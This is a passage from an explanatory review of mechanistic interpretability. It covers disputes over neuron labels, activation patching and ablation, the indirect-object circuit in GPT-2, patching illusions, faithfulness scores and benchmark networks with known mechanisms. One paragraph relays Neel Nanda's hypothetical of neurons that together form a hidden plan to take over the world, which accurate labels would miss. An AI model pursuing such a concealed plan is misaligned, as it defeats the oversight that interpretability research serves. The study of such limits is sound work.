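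Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a neuron's top examples differ between datasets partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English. If a neuron responds to some complicated property, its top examples in an encyclopedia will be the sentences with most of that property, which may happen to be about battles. Its top examples in a dataset of questions typed by internet users will be about something else. Testing the "battles" label on fresh sentences from the same encyclopedia wouldn't expose the problem, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this instability among the observations that led researchers to turn from neurons to learned dictionaries.

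### The cat and car neuron

The best-known dispute over a label concerns a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on the model's circuits by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, and many researchers took it as a sign of superposition.

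Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this reading on 15 October 2026. He describes his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis. He had reopened the familiar grid of images to look for a single thing they might have in common, and quickly settled on a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

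Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay qualified this, clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than "it's a V-shape neuron", because a pure V-shape detector should respond just as strongly to a folded napkin, while a neuron that detects cats and cars by their V shapes might not.

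Cammarata makes the larger claim that the field misread its evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he considers 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easily interpretable.

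He proposes *recursive generalization* in place of superposition. A neuron first learns to detect one thing during training, and its later meanings develop from that one. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He describes superposition as a network putting unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, so we can learn almost nothing from the grouping. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning is related to an earlier one, and a researcher can work out the connection.

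Some independent evidence suggests that the groupings aren't arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise* identified pairs of seemingly unrelated concepts that interfere with each other in two small language models. Interventions based on the shared pairs also changed the behaviour of much larger models in predictable ways, which would be surprising if each network mixed concepts at random. However, the models could also share these patterns because they learned from similar text, so this is not direct evidence that neurons grow by branching.

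Having many easily labelled neurons would not rule out superposition either, because the network could also store other features as directions across several neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are different concepts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in the early layers that were not apparent from single neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata's best new evidence about InceptionV1 concerns the late layers.

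### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

News coverage of the essay often set its new percentages beside the 1.7% from 2023. The figures measure different things.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| What they counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| What it took to pass | An automated explanation whose predictions correlated above 0.7 with the real activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

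The 2023 test measured explanations, so even a neuron with a clear meaning failed if GPT-4 missed that meaning, or spotted it but guessed the activations badly. In the 2026 audits, a neuron could pass if the auditors, using much better AI tools, saw one main meaning in it. Hindustan Times gives no scoring rule for the 70%. With a sample of 500, chance alone would move the result by only about four percentage points either way, so the uncertainty is mostly about how the auditors judged each neuron.

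The figure for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, also uses a different unit. Neurons in many recent models can have large activations of either sign, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. This is technically reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on later layers, but it also makes a high percentage easier to reach. For example, a neuron that activates positively for dogs and negatively for tax law counts as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

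Besides the 90% of neurons with one main job, Cammarata reports about 7% with two related jobs and 2% to 4% that he and his colleagues do not yet understand. He calls the audits preliminary and says the shares depend on how much one counts weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He would rather not reduce the question to a single score, but says he kept a number because early readers felt lost without one.

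He also cites a low figure from Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which human raters using a rubric gave the median neuron 0 out of 14. Comparing this figure with Qwen3-32B raises the same problem, because the judges and the scoring rule differ, and so does the model, which had only one layer in the 2023 paper.

A fair comparison would score the 2026 explanations of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons by the 2023 rule, on the same kind of passages. This would show how much of the rise comes from better explanations. Some of it probably does, since modern language models are far better at spotting patterns than GPT-4 was.

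### How other researchers replied

Early reactions ranged from euphoria to indifference. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay "as a major moment in scientific history". The writer Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, was nearly as enthusiastic at first, but in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* he acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

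Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This seems right, especially about recursive generalization. "Iy" is related to "diy", and "diy" to "do it yourself", but a long enough chain of such links could connect almost anything to anything. If every chain counts as a single meaning, the share of neurons with a single meaning will be high whatever the network does.

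According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes two more replies from an *MIT Technology Review* article. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the precision and recall study, regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

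In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it good work that provides an important update about how language models form concepts, but he points out that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

### The companion paper

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. The paper does not directly confirm the 90% figure, because that audit used a different model. It also uses a different definition, grouping a neuron's activations into modes according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output, and treating the similarity of the texts as secondary. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that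 accounted for nearly all of their effect. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with values guessed from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
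- **Synthesis.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better evidence than the essay's audit, because the descriptions could have failed them. The detection figure is the easiest to overrate. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be right. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier. The label "American places" would score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because few random passages mention any American place.

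Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also found that neurons influence the model mostly when they are strongly active. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. If this holds generally, errors about weak activations matter less than the baking example suggests. It would also explain how researchers can disagree about the same neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activations, but that the meanings of their top activations can be as clear as those of features in transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP layer.

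But the remaining 7.8% is still many neurons. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure had also left out an expert that is active for every token in the model it tested. When the group included that expert, the share kept under Goodfire's rule was about 18%. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one prediction could involve a very large number of labels. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim itself, but had not published the results as of 28 November.

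### Telling a broad label from a stretched one

A label can be correct even if it covers very different inputs. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical observer who has never heard of entropy and is studying a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. The observer would see a mix of two concepts because they lack the single concept that covers both. Unlike a label stretched to cover unrelated inputs, entropy also predicts new cases correctly. For example, it rises when ice melts, even though the temperature stays the same.

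For the InceptionV1 neuron, the competing labels disagree about some images, and those are the ones to test.

| | With a V shape | Without a V shape |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat or car** | Both labels predict activity | Only "cats and cars" predicts activity |
| **Anything else** | Only "V shape" predicts activity | Neither predicts activity |

Pool tables and flames belong in the lower left cell and support the V-shape label. But they are weak evidence, because someone picked them after seeing what activates the neuron. A proper test would define the label first, including how pointed a shape has to be, and have someone who has never seen the neuron's activations choose the images. It would need many cats from behind and cars from the side, as well as arrowheads and paper planes. If the neuron responds most to V-shaped cats and cars, and only weakly to images in the two cells where the labels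 disagree, the revised essay is more accurate than either simple label.

One of Cammarata's language examples comes nearer to this standard. According to Mowshowitz's extracts, Cammarata found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on some Bengali and some web addresses in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr". He had the label before he knew what the addresses contained, so he couldn't have adjusted it to fit them. A full test would also check whether the neuron stays inactive on encoded text without "pr".

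An audit of hundreds of neurons needs a null control for the auditors. One could build fake neurons by mixing the top examples of two randomly chosen real neurons, then hide the fakes among the real ones and have the auditors judge them all by the same rule. A score of 90% on real neurons is impressive if the auditors find "one main job" in only 5% of the fakes, but if they find one in 60%, much of the score comes from their skill at finding connections between examples. Random directions in activation space are another useful comparison, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues include them among their baselines.

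All of these tests use the inputs that activate a neuron, which may not reveal its meaning. Shone and Dunlap instead studied what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the word "John" in answers about both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. To find out what the neuron did in those answers, they had to switch it off and see what changed. They estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, which doesn't contradict the older finding that unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron.

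## Testing a mechanism by intervening on it

Researchers can test what a component contributes by changing its activation while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. The standard tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

### Three runs and a fraction

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, illustrates patching with two prompts. A language model should continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model keeps the information about the landmark, a researcher runs it three times:

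1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the Colosseum prompt. ("Corrupted" is the usual word for the comparison prompt, even when there is nothing wrong with it.)
3. **Patched run.** Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the clean run.

After each run, the researcher takes the logit for "Paris" and subtracts the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The share of the difference that the patch recovered is

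(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position to map where the information is at each stage.

The score can be positive even if the patch restores nothing. If the patch only damages the model until it prefers neither city, the difference is 0 and the score is (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also checking each answer separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because components add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability by very different amounts. If Paris and Rome are the only candidates, adding 2 to the difference raises the probability of Paris from 27% to 73% when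 the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4.

The choice of prompts also matters, because patching tests only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation locates the components that handle the language of the text, while comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates those that handle the kind of fact the prompt asks for. Patching between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts won't reveal components that do the same thing for both, such as any that determine that the answer should be a place.

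### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activations they replace were necessary for it. The two tests can give different results for the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that depends on two others, A and B.

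| | Patches that restore the answer | Patches that break the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **C needs both A and B** | Only C | A, B or C |
| **C needs either A or B** | A, B or C | Only C |

If component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't help because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough for C, breaking A alone does no damage because B is still right. A researcher who patches one component at a time, and only restores components or only breaks them, can therefore miss two of the three components in this mechanism.

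A high score for a late component is also weak evidence of where the network computed the answer. In the clean run, that component has received the results of earlier ones, so patching it alone may restore the answer completely. Researchers use path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. It changes what one component passes to a particular later component and leaves its other connections unchanged.

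### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, but later layers must still receive some value in its place. Suppose an attention head writes a value of 6 in some direction if a certain name came first in the sentence and 4 if it came second, and later layers have adapted to values around 5. Setting the output to zero removes the information about word order, but it also gives later layers a value they never normally receive, which alone may make the model fail. Setting it to the average, 5, removes only the information. Using the value from another prompt gives 4 or 6, so it may replace correct information with wrong information.

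| Method | What replaces the activation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Zero means "off", and later layers don't rely on the component's usual output |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | The average says nothing about the answer, and later layers cope with a value that may never occur in practice |
| Resampling | The value from another prompt | The other prompt differs only in what the researcher wants to test, and its value does no other harm in the new context |

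Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to replace a component's output with values from other prompts, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal activations. But any replacement can affect the result, so the claim "the model fails without this head" is incomplete unless the researcher says what replaced the head.

### The indirect-object circuit

The classic example of a circuit found this way comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave it a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

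They started from the output and used path patching to work backwards, finding 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main groups of heads correspond to a simple procedure:

1. Duplicate token heads notice that "John" occurs twice and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later attention away from "John" (S stands for the subject).
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

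To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated the output each head would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then tested the whole circuit by keeping its heads and replacing every other head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed any clue about which name was repeated. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, their three criteria are as follows.

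Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

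**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that the circuit performs considerably differently when v and K are both removed than when only K is removed.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either one alone gives the full logit difference of 4. A circuit with only one route is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both routes is complete. It is also minimal, because each route becomes essential once the other is removed.

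The indirect-object circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the model rose to as much as 3.09, close to the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1%, even though the researchers could choose a favourable set of other heads to remove first when testing each one.

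A simpler circuit without some of these heads was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, though the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both. The analysis also left out the MLPs, even though the model could not do the task when all MLPs after the first layer were disabled.

A prediction that the researchers derived from the circuit is more persuasive. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that is not repeated, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The longer text did not cause the errors, since the rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without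 the circuit.

### Backup heads and heads that push the wrong way

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little or behave differently, did the copying instead. The researchers included eight of them in the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

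A small effect from ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because other components can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would reduce the difference by only 0.6. Path patching can avoid this problem by measuring the head's direct effect on the output while other heads keep their original activations.

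Some heads also consistently lower the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and leaving them out can make an incomplete circuit appear to match the full model perfectly. Suppose helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also reaches 4. Comparing the full probability distributions over next tokens makes this mistake easier to spot, but it also penalises differences unrelated to the task.

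### When the patch creates the effect

Researchers often want to know which direction inside a component carries a feature, so they patch only the part of the activation along that direction. If A is the clean activation, B the corrupted one and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

B + (v·A − v·B) v,

where v·A is the reading of A along v. If the answer changes, it is tempting to conclude that the model uses v to represent the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong.

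A component's activation might be just two numbers. The first differs between the two prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is the same for both prompts, but changing it would affect the output. A researcher then patches along the diagonal, which mixes the two numbers equally.

| | First number (no effect on the output) | Second number (affects the output) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 0 |
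| Corrupted run | −2 | 0 |
| After patching both numbers | 2 | 0 |
| After patching along the diagonal | 0 | 2 |

Patching along the diagonal adds 2 to each number. The second number was 0 in both original runs, but the patch raises it to 2, and the output changes. The patch has used a difference that normally has no effect on the output to activate a route that the model was not using.

This is a realistic risk because researchers often find directions by optimising for the strongest effect on the output. The risk is especially high when they search among the neurons inside an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so many differences between neuron activations don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues searched one of these MLPs and found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names in the indirect-object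 task, even though the MLP contributed almost nothing to the circuit.

The paper connects the illusion to attempts to edit facts in language models. A small change to one layer's weights can make a model give a new answer about a landmark's location even if that layer never stored the old one. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

One simple check is to patch the whole component. This has no effect in the example, which should make a researcher suspicious of the diagonal. Another is to remove the part of the direction that later layers can't use and see whether the effect remains. Random directions are a weak control here because few of them will combine the two ingredients as well as an optimised direction does.

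The problem doesn't rule out patching along directions altogether. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for name position in the residual stream, where the known circuit suggested it would be, and further experiments supported its role. They acknowledge that an MLP could in principle contain two real representations that normally cancel out, but consider this unlikely as a general explanation because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that communicate a feature.

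### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Automated methods search for circuits with high faithfulness scores, so the score needs to be able to recognise a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does. They used published circuits for four tasks in small language models, along with ten artificial networks with known mechanisms, and proceeded in four steps:

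1. They swapped some components of each circuit for the same number of outside components, which produced many circuits of equal size.
2. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the full model.
3. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For the task of comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.)
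4. They counted a pair as misranked if the score preferred the circuit that did worse on the second set.

The result depended heavily on what replaced the signals from outside the circuit. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
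| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation was no better than a coin toss for comparing years, misranking about half of the pairs of circuits. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by about 26 percentage points on average.

Geng and colleagues then ran four automated discovery methods on the same tasks and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Under resampling, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, but it was worse by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, one point is about three answers in 300. Pairs counted no matter how small the difference, so some of these cases may be near ties that another set of prompts would reverse, though this is less likely to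 explain the larger losses under zero ablation.

The proposed explanation is *context distortion*, in which replacing the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network changes how those components behave. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well than another circuit.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and in which the worse circuit trailed by at least half a point. They restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 pairs, they found a combination that reversed the ranking on both the search prompts and the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

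This is good evidence that context affects rankings. It is weaker evidence that context made the original ranking wrong, because a search with 50 attempts might also reverse many correct rankings. It would help to measure how often that happens. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score because, as they acknowledge, restored signals can also supply information that a circuit couldn't compute alone.

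The measure of how often a circuit agrees with the full model on held-out prompts has a similar limitation. It requires replacing everything outside the circuit, which the researchers did by resampling. A circuit that scores worse has therefore only been shown to be worse under resampling, and this gives faithfulness scores based on resampling an advantage over the other two. The study shows that common ways of judging circuits can disagree substantially, but it doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

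### One behaviour, several circuits

Even a perfect score can fail to show which mechanism a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

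One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true but not both are. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and return true if either holds. These procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues followed the two main strategies in the field. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then tried to interpret the neurons in each one. They found many circuits that computed XOR without errors, and the neurons in a single circuit had several valid interpretations.

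They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might hold their intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network by patching, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places.

These explanations made conflicting claims about what the network computes or where. Explanations can harmlessly differ when one is more detailed or when they address different questions, but these had the same purpose and level of detail. *Dead Salmons* treats this non-identifiability as the deepest problem for interpretability.

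XOR has only four possible inputs, which makes accidental matches easy, and a richer task rules out more candidates. But a large model also has far more subsets of components, too many to check them all. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites recent work arguing that a single task in a large language model can also have several faithful circuits with different structures.

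How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Méloux and colleagues consider this position defensible. But a safety reviewer who wants to know whether a model follows a certain procedure can't settle the question with tests that a different procedure also passes.

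### Consistency and specificity

Researchers usually describe a circuit as belonging to a task, as in "the addition circuit". This suggests that the model uses roughly the same components for different additions, and that those components matter more for addition than for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both assumptions on six tasks in five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights.

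For each example of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They measured *consistency* as the share of each example's selected components that belonged to the task's circuit. For *specificity*, they set the outputs of the task's circuit to zero, measured how much accuracy on that task fell, and subtracted the average fall when they zeroed the other tasks' circuits instead. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each component's importance without patching it separately. EAP-IG uses gradients, while RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance score passed back through the network layer by layer.

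| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads and MLP blocks:** consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| **Heads and MLP blocks:** specificity | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| **Single neurons:** consistency | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| **Single neurons:** specificity | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent, because few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

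On most tasks, removing the larger components did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. But comparing against random components cannot distinguish components specific to a task from those the model needs for almost everything. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani note that shared components may be worth studying in their own right, since reusing the same operations could help a model generalise. The addition circuit was an exception. Removing the components found only in that circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but by 25% on the other tasks.

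Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. On an overlap scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56.

Comparisons between models can be just as fragile. When Sheng and Fu compared two transformers trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs, apparently strong evidence of a shared mechanism came mostly from how their program broke ties. One was an ordinary model, and the other had been trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in each circuit had an overlap of 0.666. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap dropped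 to 0.028. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.005, since each model has 1,024 heads.

Their second measure, which compared groups of connections, gave 0.163, hardly different from the 0.155 they got by drawing groups at random according to their scores. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the cutoff, how ties are handled, and a random baseline for any overlap.

In larger models, researchers often replace parts of the model with an auxiliary network whose features are easier to interpret, then trace the circuit through this replacement. Ladner and Althoff (2026) stress in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that the results apply to the original model only as far as the replacement computes the same thing. Even if intervening on a feature shows convincingly how the replacement works, researchers must still check the prediction in the original model.

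### What an intervention lets someone claim

Interventions provide the main evidence for two claims in the opening ladder: that the network uses a property, and that certain components produce a behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on the test.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A clean activation restores the answer | It carries enough information to change the answer on these prompts | Whether the model computed that information there |
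| A corrupted activation breaks the answer | The model's performance on these prompts depends on the original activation | Whether the component matters specifically for this task |
| Removing a component changes little | The model can manage without it, given this replacement | Whether it normally does the work and a backup took over |
| Patching along a direction changes the answer | Changing the activation in this way can control the output | Whether the model normally uses this direction |
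| A circuit reproduces the behaviour alone | These components are sufficient, given what replaced the rest | Whether it is the only such circuit, or the one the full model relies on |

All of these claims concern the prompts in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow contrasts, such as swapping one name for another, to find components, and a much wider range of prompts to confirm a circuit. To confirm it, researchers replace everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives changes to every variable the circuit is supposed to handle. In the indirect-object task, those variables are the names, their order and which one is repeated.

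## Networks whose mechanism is already known

A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the circuit the network uses. To find out how often a method identifies the right mechanism, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know.

Many studies have tested interpretability methods against circuits that people found by hand, especially the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show in *INTERPBENCH* why this circuit is a poor standard for such tests. They resampled each component's activation and measured how often the model's answer changed. Some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Resampling the first MLP's activation changed 99.9% of answers, although the published circuit contains no MLPs.

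Researchers have four better ways to get an answer key.

| Where the network comes from | How researchers know its mechanism | How it differs from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| They compile a program into weights | They have the program | No training, and most weights are zero |
| They train a network to follow a program | Training penalises departures from the program | Natural-looking weights, but tiny and limited to one task |
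| They solve a small trained network by hand | They read the algorithm from the weights and test it | Ordinary training, but tiny and limited to one task |
| They train a language model with few non-zero weights | They prune it until a readable circuit remains | Trained on real text, but with very few connections |

### Compiling a program into weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Some operations select positions in a text and average the values there, as attention does. Others change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer.

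For example, one program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "c x a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the transformer, an MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. Anyone who analyses this network can compare their explanation with the source code.

The network's mechanism is known with certainty, but the network is very unlike a trained one. Gupta and colleagues note that most of its weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method that only looked for non-zero weights might therefore do well on this network but be useless on any ordinary model.

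### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to implement known mechanisms while having more natural weights. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs, such as one that flags spam keywords, and the other implements a simplified indirect-object circuit.

They first match each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of a new network. The new network also has spare components with no counterpart. Training then repeats three steps, using pairs of inputs called the base and the source:

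1. **Match the assigned components.** Choose a component of the compiled network, run the network on the base input, and replace the component's activation with its value on the source input. Make the same replacement in the new network. Adjust the new network's weights to bring the two outputs closer together.
2. **Stop the spare components from interfering.** Replace a spare component's activation in the same way. Adjust the weights so that the network still gives the correct answer for the base input.
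3. **Learn the task.** Run the new network without any replacement and adjust its weights towards the correct answer.

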